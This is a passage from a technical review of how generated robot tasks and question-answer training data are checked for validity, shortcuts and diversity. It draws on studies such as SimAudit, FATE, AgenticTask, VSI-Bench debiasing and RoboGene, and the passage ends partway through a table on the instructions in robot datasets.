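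The robot completed about 38% of the tasks it attempted. Wang and colleagues sorted the failures by apparent cause. Each figure below is a share of all attempted tasks. "Atomic" tasks need one skill, such as closing a door, and "composite" tasks combine several.

| Apparent cause of failure | Atomic tasks | Composite tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's planning, grasping or recovery | 12% | 26% | 38% |
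| The software interface | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| The design of the task | 0% | 12% | 12% |

Suspected design faults therefore explain only about a fifth of the failures, and some of those suspicions may be wrong. Wang and colleagues give the example of an object whose body is too wide for the gripper but that the robot could pick up by its handle.

Completion rates like this one cannot show which system generates better tasks. *Scene2Demo* (2026), which rebuilds a scene from a single photograph, reports that its robot succeeded on 71.6% of 102 generated scene-task pairs. Its tasks were simple and its executor was different, so the gap of more than 30 points could be due entirely to the robot and the difficulty of the tasks.

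### Why an unresolved task may still be good

Wang and colleagues also inspected 400 generated tasks for an "execution witness", a continuous run from the initial state to the goal. They found one for 34 of the 151 atomic tasks (23%) and for 1 of the 249 composite tasks.

The failed searches do not show that the other 248 composite tasks are broken. A failed search is only weak evidence that a task is impossible, and most of these searches failed mainly because of problems with the inspection software. For 127 of the 248, the main obstacle was that the software could not yet handle the task's goal or actions, and in 76 of these it could not interpret the requirements. Another 43 ran into problems with the interface or with restoring the saved scene. For the remaining 78, the main obstacle was the attempt to execute the task. The share of valid composite tasks therefore remains almost completely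 unknown.

PARTNR also shows that an executor can fail at tasks that are possible. A scripted expert that knew every object's location and could read the success check completed 84% of the tasks, while people working alone completed 93% of the validation tasks. A developer who kept only the tasks the script completed would probably have thrown away good ones.

Calling a task bad requires direct evidence of a fault, such as a contradictory goal or a required object that is missing from the scene. AgenticTask records each check as pass, fail or unknown, and a task with no failures but at least one unknown stays pending.

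An unresolved task does little direct harm in imitation learning, because without a successful run there is no demonstration to copy. In reinforcement learning, however, the policy may waste thousands of attempts on an impossible task.

### What each kind of check can miss

Developers use five main kinds of check, and each leaves different faults undetected.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
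|---|---|---|
| The code runs | The simulator can load the task | A goal or success check that does not match the instruction |
| The physics settles | Objects stay where the scene puts them | Whether the robot can reach, grasp or move them |
| An executor succeeds | At least one route leads to an outcome that the success check accepts | Wrong outcomes that also pass, and correct ones that fail |
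| A judge model approves | The task looks right to a model | Problems of contact and motion, and misreadings that the judge shares with the generator |
| A person approves | The task makes sense to someone | Errors buried in code, or in movements that a still image cannot show |

*RoboPlayground* (2026), a system that turns plain-language descriptions into tests for robots, applies several of these checks to the same tasks. A task passes its "smoke test" if it runs for 10 simulation steps without crashing. *RoboPlayground* notes that such a task can still be semantically wrong. For instance, a task to put a cup in the sink would pass even if the cup were already there.

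Checks on a motionless scene find more faults but still miss many. *FATE* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) generated tasks for a robot arm on a mobile base. Without auditing, only 12.6% of the tasks were feasible. Auditing and repairing each scene before execution raised this to 65.4%. At that stage almost 94% of the scenes were valid, but the robot could complete the task in only about 70% of those. Adding checks and repairs during execution raised the share of feasible tasks to 92.1%. The improvement from these added checks was largest for contact-heavy tasks such as opening a sliding window, where scene checks alone gave 20.6% and the full system about 88%. FATE's own verification pipeline produced these figures, so the 92.1% partly reflects how well the system satisfies its own tests.

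An executor's success shows that the success check accepts one correct attempt, but not whether it rejects incorrect ones. Dong and colleagues note that GenSim found that a task could pass all its automated checks even though the behaviour did not match the instruction.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, set out to find such errors in three widely used robot benchmarks. Their tool, SimAudit, works in four steps:

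1. A language model writes down what the instruction requires, and separately what the code of the success check accepts.
2. Where the two differ, the model proposes situations that the check might misjudge.
3. It builds each situation in the simulator and runs the original check.
4. A second model looks at images of the result and decides whether the robot has done the task. It sees the check's verdict but never the code, so the code's logic cannot influence its judgement.

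The first model proposed 568 situations across 142 tasks, and the check returned the predicted verdict in 183 of those situations. After reviewing the images and removing duplicates, Song and colleagues counted 61 distinct defects in 49 of the 142 tasks. In 40 of these, the check accepted an unfinished task, and in 21 it rejected a finished one.

One check accepted a failed attempt to place a computer mouse on a stand. The gripper was still holding the mouse 21 cm above the stand, but the check was based on the command to open the gripper, not the position of its fingers. Another check was meant to test whether a robot had shaken a bottle, but it passed when the robot lifted the bottle 3 cm. About half of the 61 defects were in RoboTwin 2.0, which uses a test configuration only if a scripted expert passes it. The expert always completes the task in the intended way, so it never exposes checks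 that accept unfinished work or reject unusual solutions.

Song and colleagues then repaired the checks and rescored attempts by existing policies, which changed the verdict for up to 9.1% of a policy's attempts. The true number of defects may be higher, since SimAudit finds only those that its model proposes and that the images can confirm. People wrote the original checks, but generated checks have defects too. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), audit agents found that the generated checks for a labelling simulation rejected valid work because a part had moved 60 mm, which exceeded a 50 mm limit not stated in the task.

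A judge model is cheaper to run than a robot, but it is weakest at detecting faults that appear only during movement. FATE's judge caught 94% of the semantic faults that humans labelled (such as an object unsuited to the request), 85% of the geometric faults, and 81% of the movement faults. The share of its reported faults that were false alarms rose in the same order, from 4% for semantic faults to 15% for movement faults.

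It also matters whether the judge is independent of the model that wrote the task. *RoboLab* (2026) used OpenAI's o1 both to write tasks and to judge whether their success conditions matched the instructions. If o1 misread an instruction when it wrote the check, it might well misread it the same way when judging. Using a different model as the judge would help, and so would hiding the check's code from the judge, as SimAudit does.

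People make mistakes too, especially when they have to read code. Chang and colleagues had 22 people verify tasks either as text or as diagrams that showed where each object should go. People worked 2.6 times as fast and were 8% more accurate with the diagrams. RoboPlayground's reviewers look at rendered snapshots, which can show where a bottle ended up but not whether the robot shook it.

### Repairing failed tasks

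When a task fails a check, a developer can discard it and generate another, or use the diagnosis to repair it. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches in AgenticTask.

| Method | Tasks saved | Time per saved task | Model calls per saved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate another | 96.5% | 21.6 s | 0.12 |
| Repair | 97.2% | 23.3 s | 0.31 |

For every 1,000 candidates, repair saves about seven more tasks but takes about half an hour longer and needs about 185 more model calls. Each additional task takes more than four minutes, compared with about 22 seconds for a task generated without repair. Repair had little room to help because nearly every candidate was saved without it, and a saved task may still fail the physical checks. Repair could be more worthwhile when failures are concentrated in one kind of task, such as opening drawers, because replacing each failed drawer task with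 an easier kind would make the data less diverse.

Repair makes a much bigger difference when the goal is a successful demonstration. In *EmbodiedSmith*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) had a language model plan 16 tasks and revise each plan for up to 30 rounds, using feedback from the robot's attempts in simulation. The final plans succeeded in 54% to 72% of tests on fresh variations of the scene, depending on the group of tasks, compared with 0% to 4% for plans made without this feedback. With feedback, the model wrote 3 to 12 times as much output.

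A repaired task may no longer require the same skill. FATE repaired 298 of the 333 failures it detected. It can swap or resize objects, replace a verb with a less specific one, skip a step whose result is already in place, or rewrite the reward. In one task, which involved heating food in a microwave, FATE made the request sensible by replacing a raw egg with a ready meal. When an object later collided with the opening during insertion, FATE resized it, which made the task possible but removed the need for precise placement. If a system does this routinely, its data will contain fewer tight fits than a real kitchen does.

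EmbodiedSmith keeps the success criteria fixed during repair, so it can't make a task easier by loosening them. However, it can still add, replace, resize or move objects, and Dong and colleagues warn that the edited scene may be an easier version of the task. For example, if the robot has to put a cup on a tray, enlarging the tray and moving it next to the cup would make the task almost trivial without changing the success check.

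How often this happens is unknown. In the tests described above, Qin and colleagues kept the objects and their layout unchanged during repair and let the model revise only the plan and the robot's starting position. The large gains therefore show that revising plans works, but are not evidence for or against editing scenes.

Other systems restrict what a repair can change. AgenticTask lists the requirements that every version of a task must preserve, so its agent cannot get a task accepted by choosing an easier destination. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* forbids its task-writing agent to alter the physics of existing objects. *Awomo-SimDataEngine* (2026) sorts failures into six causes, such as a faulty task description, bad geometry or a weak controller, and edits the scene only when the scene is at fault. The revised scene must pass the same checks again, but a repair that made the task easier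 by enlarging a tray and moving it closer could still pass. To catch such a change, a developer would need to compare sizes and distances before and after the repair, or limit in advance how far they can change.

### Checks in 19 systems

Developers apply the three tests of a generated task unevenly, as the counts from Dong and colleagues' comparison of 19 systems show.

| Property | Checked in full | Checked in part | Not checked |
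|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Learnability | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| Relevance | 0 | 1 | 18 |

The table records whether a system runs a check, not how many faults the check catches, so even the first row is less reassuring than it looks. AutoRT, for instance, gets full credit for validity although only a judge model approves its tasks. Six of the 19 systems rely at least partly on a successful demonstration to accept a task, a method with the weakness that Song and colleagues found. None of the acceptance methods in the table involves staging wrong outcomes to test whether the success check rejects them.

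Whether a task appears learnable also depends on which agent attempts it. Dong and colleagues say that FATE checks learnability, but FATE bases its repairs on the failures of its own executor. A task that this executor can complete may still be far too hard for the policy that later trains on it.

Even WEDGE, the only system with partial credit for relevance, bases practice only on the learner's own failures, which may have little to do with the ability the developer wants.

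## Tests of generated question-answer data

A robot can test a generated task by attempting it, but not a question-answer pair. Developers still train on very large numbers of these pairs. *RDT2* (2026) describes a robot policy pretrained on more than 12 million of them from general and robot-related datasets. One of those datasets, ShareRobot, has over a million pairs about planning, motion and the use of objects. The answers in generated pairs come from a simulator's records, a model's interpretation of images, or a robot's own sensors.

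### Answers from simulator state

*LEGENT* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that generates questions such as "Where is the orange?" together with a scene that determines the answer. A program furnishes a simulated home and puts an orange on the sofa. A language model reads a text description of the home, looks up the orange's identifier and writes two lines of code, one to find the orange and one to say that it is on the sofa. A path planner then steers the simulated agent along the shortest route until the orange comes into view, and the system records the images and movements. The example has to include the search because the trained agent, unlike the language model, will not have a description to answer from. For large datasets, the system uses fixed templates instead of the language model.

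A model trained on 10,000 of these trajectories found the object and answered correctly 94% of the time in one-room homes, but only 52% in two-room homes, which were not in its training data for this task. Another version, which was also trained to walk to a user, including in two-room homes, scored 65% in two-room homes. Better movement probably explains the improvement, although Cheng and colleagues tested on only 100 trajectories, so chance may account for part of it. They give no error rate for the generated data.

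An answer computed from exact coordinates is true, but the agent may still be unable to see the objects involved. *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fills question templates from simulator geometry. It then uses visibility checks to guard against questions about objects the camera cannot see, and margin filters to remove comparisons that are too close to call.

### How a wrong depth becomes a wrong answer

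Suppose the question is whether the mug or the plate is closer to the sink. In the table below, the first coordinate is the distance to the right of the camera's centre line and the second is the depth, both in metres. All three objects are at the same height, so the distance between two of them is

$$d=\sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2+(z_1-z_2)^2}$$

| Object | True position | True distance to sink | Estimated position | Estimated distance to sink |
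|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | (0, 2.0) | – | (0, 2.0) | – |
| Mug | (0.5, 2.0) | 0.50 m | (0.6, 2.4) | 0.72 m |
| Plate | (−0.3, 1.4) | 0.67 m | (−0.3, 1.4) | 0.67 m |

With the true positions, the answer is the mug. A model estimating depth from a photograph places the mug 20% too far away. This also increases the mug's estimated sideways offset by 20%, because the mug must stay on the same line of sight, so the answer changes to the plate.

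An error in overall scale makes measurements wrong but does not affect comparisons. If the model had overestimated every depth by 20%, all the distances would have grown by 20%. The comparison would still have been right, but the answer to a question about the distance in centimetres would have been wrong.

A margin filter catches some of these mistakes. If it required a gap of at least 10 cm, it would discard the pair in the table, where the estimated distances differ by 5 cm. But with a 30% error in the mug's depth, the estimated gap is 21 cm, so the wrong answer would pass the filter. The filter also misses wrong labels. If a detector labels a bowl 20 cm from the sink as "the plate", the answer is wrong even if every coordinate is accurate and the gap is wide.

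### Answers from a model's reading of images

Vision-language models can write the questions and answers themselves, which allows a wider range of questions than templates do. *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control* (2026) found that a single request to such a model, given a long robot recording, often produced incorrect or invented pairs. Its pipeline therefore splits the work:

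1. Object detectors and a vision-language model describe a segment of the recording, including where the objects are and what the robot did.
2. The system combines these descriptions into one text.
3. A language model writes a question about a randomly chosen frame, and its answer. Without a specified frame, the questions tended to concentrate on the beginning of the recording.
4. A language model rates each pair for correctness and relevance to the task.

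The last step can catch an answer that contradicts the description, but if the rating model has only that description to check against, it cannot catch mistakes in the description itself. For example, if the detector labelled a mug as a bowl, the error would remain in the question, the answer and the review.

### Answers from recorded robot state

A robot's sensors provide evidence that does not depend on interpreting an image. *Robo2VLM* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings of robots that people teleoperated. These contain camera images and, in most cases, the gripper's position and how far it was open. Some also contain force readings.

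A language model first extracts the target object from the recording's instruction. Rules then divide the recording into phases, such as approach, contact and release, according to the gripper's opening, how fast the opening is changing, and the force on the gripper. The system picks informative frames from these phases and fills in question templates. To find the direction from the gripper to a cup, the system uses the point where the gripper interacts with the cup as the cup's position. If the gripper is 25 cm above and 15 cm behind that point, the cup is lower and further forward.

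Wrong options also come from the templates. In questions about direction, many wrong options share a component with the right answer, such as "lower", which makes them harder to rule out. In questions with five options, the system replaces the correct option with "None of the above" one time in five. The method produced over 3 million pairs from 176,000 recordings, and Chen, Xie and colleagues kept 684,710 of them.

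Sensor-based answers can be wrong too. The rule for contact requires a force reading above a threshold, so that a gripper closing on nothing does not count. If a dataset has no force readings, the rule omits this requirement, so an empty grasp can be counted as contact. Chen, Xie and colleagues also warn that poor calibration of the original recordings makes the generated pairs worse.

They had one expert spend two hours reviewing 200 pairs and marking those that were ambiguous or impossible to answer. They then revised the templates and added filters for problems such as tiny images, hidden grippers and contradictory answers about the same image. They do not report how many of the 200 pairs were faulty or an error rate for the final dataset.

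A human evaluator later correctly answered 97% of the questions about whether the robot could reach an object, but only 60% of those about the direction from gripper to object. Chen, Xie and colleagues suggest that a single image may not contain enough depth information to answer the direction questions. An answer can therefore be true according to the sensors but impossible to work out from the image, and training on such pairs teaches a model to guess.

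Fine-tuning on up to 50,000 of the questions raised one model's accuracy on reachability questions from 29% to 80%. These are yes-or-no questions with a few extra options, so some of the improvement could come from learning which answer is usually right.

### Answering without seeing the scene

A blind test measures this kind of guessing by giving the model the question and any answer options, but no image or video. Text-only baselines date back to the original VQA benchmark for visual question answering in 2015. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also cites a 2016 result from the Visual7W benchmark, where models given only the question and the possible answers were competitive with models also given the image.

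Brown and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can answer visual questions without seeing the images or video. It can use knowledge from pretraining, such as the rough height of a refrigerator, or it can learn regularities in a particular set of questions. In VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding with 5,130 questions about videos of indoor scenes, the answer to over half of the counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench, another spatial benchmark, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that involve them, and a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 questions that involve one.

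An ordinary blind test can miss the second problem, because the model has not yet learned the regularities. Brown and colleagues therefore divide a benchmark into five parts, train a text-only model on the questions and answers in four of them, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this for each part. Training raised the text-only score from 24.7 to 42.7 on VSI-Bench and from 47.3 to 60.3 on CV-Bench. It made almost no difference on MMMU, a benchmark of specialist knowledge that does not use templates.

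The same regularities affect training data, because developers often use the same templates to write training and test questions. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 questions from separate scenes, and fine-tuned a video model on them. They tested the model with and without the video, on the original benchmark and on VSI-Bench-Debiased, a version from which they removed many of the guessable questions.

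| Score | Original, with video | Original, blind | Debiased, with video | Debiased, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.7 | 25.9 | 31.3 | 20.3 |
| After training | 57.1 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 32.0 |
| Gain | 20.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 11.7 |

On the original benchmark, training helped the blind model almost as much as the sighted one. The sighted model's 20-point gain is therefore poor evidence that it used the video to answer, though it may have. On the debiased version, the advantage of seeing the video grew by 5.7 points during training, compared with 1.6 on the original.

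Hand-written filters deleted 54% of the benchmark, including 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. This made the answers harder to guess but also changed the mix of questions. Shortcuts remain, since the blind score still rose to 32.0. The choice of questions did matter, however, because deleting the same number at random left the gap between the sighted and blind scores unchanged.

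*Beyond 3D VQAs* (2026) exposed the size shortcut more directly by putting the average room and object sizes from VSI-Bench's answers into the prompts of untuned models. These averages were enough to solve a significant part of the benchmark. The paper also reports that some models' gains on VSI-Bench came with losses of up to 7.7% on other spatial benchmarks, which suggests that these models had learned the dataset's typical values.

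Some improvements remain on the debiased test. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026), which alternates between improving its training data and its model, reports scores of about 63 on the original version and 57 on the debiased one. This 6.3-point drop is close to the 5.4-point drop of Brown and colleagues' model before any training on template questions, so most of it may reflect harder questions. *SpatialDuet* (2026), which routes each question to one of two specialist models, improved on a baseline model by 6.9 points on its VSI-Bench test questions and by a similar amount on the debiased ones. Comparing gains over a baseline is more informative than comparing one model's scores on two sets of questions.

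Shortcuts can also come from other parts of the input. In *On the Strengths and Weaknesses of Data for Open-set Embodied Assistance* (2026), one dataset pairs questions with recordings that include the list of actions taken. A model could answer many of these questions from the list alone, so a second dataset uses the same question templates but supplies only video.

### Better answers and better actions

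None of these tests shows whether training on the question-answer pairs helps a robot act. To find out, researchers fine-tune a vision-language model on the pairs, turn it into a policy by training it on robot demonstrations, and compare it with a policy built from the original model. If the demonstration training is identical for both, any consistent difference in robot success comes from the question-answer pairs.

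Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *VLM4VLA* using Calvin, a simulator in which a robot arm attempts sequences of five tasks. Training on Robo2VLM's data improved the model's performance on that dataset's own question-answering test by 60%, and training on a spatial dataset improved its VSI-Bench performance by about 15%. But none of the resulting policies beat the baseline, and most were slightly worse and less consistent between training checkpoints. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, the one whose performance fell least had been trained on a mix that included general visual questions.

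The outcome also depends on the type of question and the robot task. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, trained one model separately on seven types of data, with 800,000 examples of each. The table gives the change in robot success, in percentage points, on three simulated benchmarks, with baseline rates in the column headings.

| Training data | Libero-10 (92.4%) | SimplerBridge (45.8%) | RoboCasa (49.5%) |
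|---|---|---|---|
| Locating objects or places to act on | +3.2 | −1.0 | +0.9 |
| The robot's or wearer's own view, such as what the hand holds | +2.9 | −2.6 | +0.4 |
| Robot actions written as text | +3.0 | −1.8 | +0.5 |
| Order of events in a video | +4.0 | −7.6 | −1.6 |
| Plans and reasoning | +2.8 | −8.0 | −2.0 |
| Camera position | +0.8 | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Spatial relations and distances | +0.6 | −4.4 | −0.3 |

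Questions about spatial relations and distances are the easiest to produce with geometry-based templates, but they helped least on Libero-10 and did not help on the other two benchmarks. Questions that ask the model to locate something helped most reliably.

Libero-10 involved 1,500 trials per policy, so gains of 3 or 4 points are unlikely to be due to chance in the trials. SimplerBridge involved only 288, so even the losses of about 8 points there are borderline evidence of a real difference. The RoboCasa changes are all small enough to be noise. Lin and colleagues repeated the evaluations with three random seeds, but this does not show how much the results would vary if they retrained the models.

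They also compared two ways of training on the questions. Full fine-tuning changes all the model's weights, while LoRA trains a small set of added parameters and keeps most of the original weights. GPT-5.4 scored each trained model's answers to 1,000 unseen questions on a scale of 0 to 10. The robot success rates below are averages over Libero-10 and RoboCasa, with two designs for the part of the policy that outputs actions.

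| Questions | Training method | Answer score | Change on general vision-language tests | Robot success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 71.4% |
| Locating objects | LoRA | 5.6 | +0.2 | 73.2% |
| Locating objects | Full | 6.8 | −18.2 | 68.8% |
| Own view | LoRA | 5.1 | −1.1 | 72.6% |
| Own view | Full | 7.2 | −18.9 | 67.8% |

For both types of question, the model that answered better produced the worse policy. Lin and colleagues attribute this to full fine-tuning overwriting general visual knowledge that the policy needs, and the sharp fall on general tests supports their explanation. A further experiment also supports it. When they doubled the size of the LoRA update before building the policy, the gain on Libero-10 shrank from 3.2 points to 0.3.

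Robot recordings improved the policies more than questions did. On RoboCasa, the best combination of question types raised success from 49.5% to 51.5%, while pretraining on robot recordings raised it to 54.0%. Using the questions first and then the recordings gave 55.2%, but the additional 1.2 points could be due to chance.

The content of the answers may matter more than the question-and-answer format. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to answer with the robot's next actions, encoded as tokens. This training raised success on SimplerBridge from 27.6% to 45.7% when they kept the image-processing part of the model fixed during policy training. When that part could continue learning, as it normally would, success rose only from 56.3% to 59.4%, or about three more successes in 96 trials. The action data therefore taught the model something useful about images, but ordinary policy training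 would have taught most of it anyway.

A policy can also act without being able to answer questions. Chen, Huang and colleagues extracted the vision-language model from π0.5, a VLA whose design they adapted for their own policies, and asked it multiple-choice spatial questions. It scored 0.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Unreadable responses count as wrong, so the low score probably means that robot training had destroyed the model's ability to reply in the required form, though it may still have kept the spatial information it needs for acting.

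Chen, Huang and colleagues also tested question answering and actions on the same 14 manipulation tasks. The policies tended to do better on tasks where a vision-language model answered more questions correctly, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.71. Some tasks may be easier both to answer questions about and to perform, so this does not show that improving the answers would improve the actions. Across ten navigation tasks, accuracy on questions about direction had little relation to success.

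A more direct experiment gave some policies an extra image marking the correct target, equivalent to a perfect answer about which object or place the instruction means. On new arrangements of objects, the success rate, which includes credit for approaching the right target without finishing the task, rose from 41.6% to 60.3%. Better information about the target's location can therefore improve behaviour if the policy receives it in a usable form. About 40% of attempts still failed with the target marked, and more accurate answers about its location would not have prevented those failures.

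## Measurements of diversity

The checks described so far apply to one task or one question at a time, so a dataset can pass all of them and still consist mostly of near-copies. RT-1, a widely used set of kitchen recordings, has more than 3.7 million instruction entries, but *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, 2026) reports only 577 different instructions among them, built from 49 words. The number of entries is therefore a very poor measure of how much a policy can learn from them.

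### Why generators repeat themselves

A language model given the same open-ended request many times tends to repeat a few answers. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests at successive stages of training. The answers to most requests were already close in meaning after instruction tuning, the first stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Later stages made them only slightly more alike.

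To test whether instruction tuning causes the repetition, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned a base Llama model on about 1,000 examples and asked it for metaphors. When the examples included one metaphor that used the model's existing favourite image for a topic, that image came to appear in 48% to 92% of its answers. After one example comparing time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. It adopted the sandwich image only when the examples included five to seven copies of that metaphor. Even without fine-tuning, the model chose a river 87% of the time when the prompt opened like an assistant's reply. They conclude that the preferences come from pretraining and that later training exposes and strengthens them, though they tested this only on metaphors about five topics.

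Other sources give later training a larger role in the loss of variety. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the loss to "typicality bias", the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text, which models then learn to produce. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which instruction tuning preserved diversity and training on human preferences reduced it. If any of these accounts is right, repeating the same request will mostly produce similar text.

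In *RoboGene*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a list of eight settings, including factories and medical rooms, and had it write 900 robot tasks. It placed nearly 90% of them in homes, kitchens and offices. The prompt also listed 1,137 objects, but the number of different objects GPT-4o used levelled off at about 350.

### Four measures and their blind spots

Self-BLEU measures repeated wording. It compares each task description s_i with all the others in the set S:

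$$\text{Self-BLEU}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{BLEU}\big(s_i,\,S\setminus\{s_i\}\big),\qquad \text{BLEU}=b\,(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here p_n is the share of n-word sequences in s_i that also appear in the other descriptions, and b is a penalty for very short descriptions. A lower score means more varied wording. "Use the left arm to open the drawer" scores 0.59 against the same sentence with "close" in place of "open", although the two motions are opposites. "Pick up the red mug" and "grasp the crimson cup" score close to zero because they share only the word "the", even though they describe the same action.

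Embedding similarity is meant to capture meaning. An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers, e_i, and places similar meanings close together. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation of Generative Robotic Simulations*, define the diversity of N tasks as

$$\text{div}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}e_i^{\top}e_j\Big)$$

The inner sum is a task's average similarity to the others. If that average is 0.5 for every task, the diversity is 0.69, and if it is 0.3, the diversity is 1.20. The result depends heavily on the developer's choice of embedding model.

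Coverage compares the generated tasks with a fixed list. For objects, let O be the list and O_gen the set of objects that the tasks mention:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|O_{\text{gen}}\cap O|}{|O|},\qquad \text{validity}=\frac{|O_{\text{gen}}\cap O|}{|O_{\text{gen}}|}$$

The same formulas work for verbs and rooms. In the RoboGene experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro named 515 different objects and GPT-4o named 415. Only 247 of Gemini's objects were on the list, however, compared with 353 of GPT-4o's, so the model with the higher raw count had the lower coverage. (The comparison matched exact names, so some of the rejected objects may have been synonyms.)

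A dataset can have high coverage and still contain few of the possible combinations. With 30 objects, 10 verbs and 5 rooms, 30 tasks can use every item at least once, but they include at most 2% of the 1,500 possible combinations. Wanna and colleagues found such gaps in RT-1, where the robot often picks up a banana but never moves one. Coverage also doesn't reflect frequency, since an object that appears once counts as much as one that appears a thousand times.

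None of these three measures looks at what the robot does. The fourth trains a dynamics model, which predicts the next observation from the current observation and action, and measures its mistakes. In simplified form, the error after training on m episodes is

$$E_m=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(o_t,a_t,o_{t+1})\in D}L\big(p_{\theta_m}(\cdot\mid o_t,a_t),\,o_{t+1}\big)$$

where D contains every step of all the recorded episodes, θ_m are the parameters learned from m of them, and L is the penalty for a wrong prediction. If a model trained on 10 episodes can already predict all 40, the other 30 add little. A large early error that falls as episodes are added suggests varied motion.

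Motion can also be hard to predict because the robot is failing in many ways. *Many Ways to Succeed* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a VLA for finding varied solutions. The added variety was concentrated in the successful attempts, and according to the paper, an average over all attempts can hide such a change.

### GenSim, RoboGen and BBSEA compared

Chen, Xu and colleagues applied several of these measures to 74 tasks from GenSim, 32 from RoboGen and 75 from BBSEA, a system in which ChatGPT builds each demonstration from ready-made movements. They also scored the quality of the tasks and tested whether policies trained on the tasks could handle new variations.

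Judge models scored quality by rating the realism of each scene from 1 to 5 based on images, and the robot's completion of the task from 0 to 10 based on eight frames of video. RoboGen scored well on completion but poorly on realism, because its objects often collided when the scene loaded and left it cluttered. GenSim had the most realistic scenes but a low completion score.

Eighteen robotics researchers scored ten tasks from RoboGen and ten from GenSim to check the judges. The published scores for these 20 tasks only partly support the claim by Chen, Xu and colleagues that their automatic scores are highly consistent with human judgement. The correlations below, calculated from those scores, are for GPT-4V, the strongest judge of completion.

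| Correlation between GPT-4V and people | RoboGen | GenSim |
|---|---|---|
| Scene realism | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Task completion | 0.55 | 0.17 |

With ten tasks in each cell, even the two higher correlations could be due to chance. GPT-4V also ranked the two systems in the opposite order from people on completion. People gave GenSim's tasks an average of 7.7 and RoboGen's 7.4, while GPT-4V gave them 5.1 and 6.7. Chen, Xu and colleagues suspect that GenSim's overhead camera views made the tasks harder for GPT-4V to judge, so GenSim's low completion score in the main comparison may be GPT-4V's error. The other two models' completion scores were uninformative, since LLaVA gave all 20 tasks an 8 and Cambrian gave 17 of them a zero.

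The table shows the results for diversity and for the trained policies. The dynamics errors and policy scores are ranges across groups of similar tasks, such as stacking or opening drawers.

| | GenSim | RoboGen | BBSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description diversity, MiniLM | 0.75 | 0.84 | 1.28 |
| Description diversity, MPNet | 0.70 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| Description diversity, Llama-3.1-70B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
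| Description diversity, Llama-3.2-90B | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Dynamics error after 10 episodes | 68–245 | 16–46 | 402–562 |
| Dynamics error after 40 episodes | 14.5–29.6 | 6.4–14.5 | 69.6–87.9 |
| Policy score on varied tasks | 0.08–0.32 | 0 | 0 |

BBSEA has by far the most varied descriptions when measured with MiniLM, but GenSim's are more varied than BBSEA's when measured with Llama-3.2-90B. The MiniLM scores correspond to an average similarity of roughly 0.28 for BBSEA and 0.47 for GenSim. The Llama-3.2-90B figures are about 0.75 and 0.71, so nearly all the tasks score as very similar to one another, and GenSim ranks above BBSEA by only a small margin.

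BBSEA's drawer tasks give some reason to trust MiniLM more here. Many of them have almost identical descriptions, such as "open the drawer using handle". With MiniLM, the drawer group has a diversity of 0.37, compared with 1.22 for the table-top group. With both Llama models, the drawer group scores slightly higher than the table-top group, which is hard to reconcile with these descriptions. A developer can check any embedding model this way by measuring the diversity it gives for a group of obvious near-copies.

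The diversity of descriptions also often differed from the diversity of motions. RoboGen's table-top tasks had fairly varied descriptions (0.88 according to MiniLM) but the lowest dynamics error of any group, because every trajectory of a given task began in the same state. BBSEA's drawer tasks had the most repetitive descriptions and the second-highest dynamics error. Part of that error may come from failed attempts, because Chen, Xu and colleagues did not apply BBSEA's usual filter for success. The simulators also differ in how their scenes look and how the robot moves, so comparisons of dynamics error are more reliable within a system than between systems.

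For the last test, Chen, Xu and colleagues trained an imitation-learning policy on each group of tasks, with 40 trajectories per task. They then tested the policies after changing the objects, their colours and the starting positions. Policies trained on RoboGen and BBSEA tasks never succeeded. Those trained on GenSim tasks scored between 0.08 and 0.32, but GenSim's score includes partial credit for each completed step, whereas the other two scores are success rates. GenSim's trajectories also consist of a few high-level movements, which are easier to imitate.

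Neither diversity measure predicted these results. BBSEA ranked first on both description diversity (with the more reliable embedding models) and dynamics error, yet its policies scored zero. The three systems differ in too many ways for this comparison to show that diversity is useless, but it does show that a high diversity score cannot replace testing a trained policy.

### Repetitive language in robot datasets

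Repetition is not unique to language models. Wanna and colleagues compared the instructions in seven robot datasets with those in three general-purpose datasets for training language and vision-language models (the last three rows of the table).

| Dataset | Source of the instructions | Entries | Different instructions | Different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | Templates | 3.7 million | 577 | 49 |
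| TacoPlay | Templates | 214,000 | 403 | 74 |
| LIBERO | Templates based on descriptions of human activity | 6,500 | 112 | 79 |
| BRIDGE | People | 864,000 | 11,693 | 1,189 |
| Language Table | People | 7.0 million | 127,370 | 928 |
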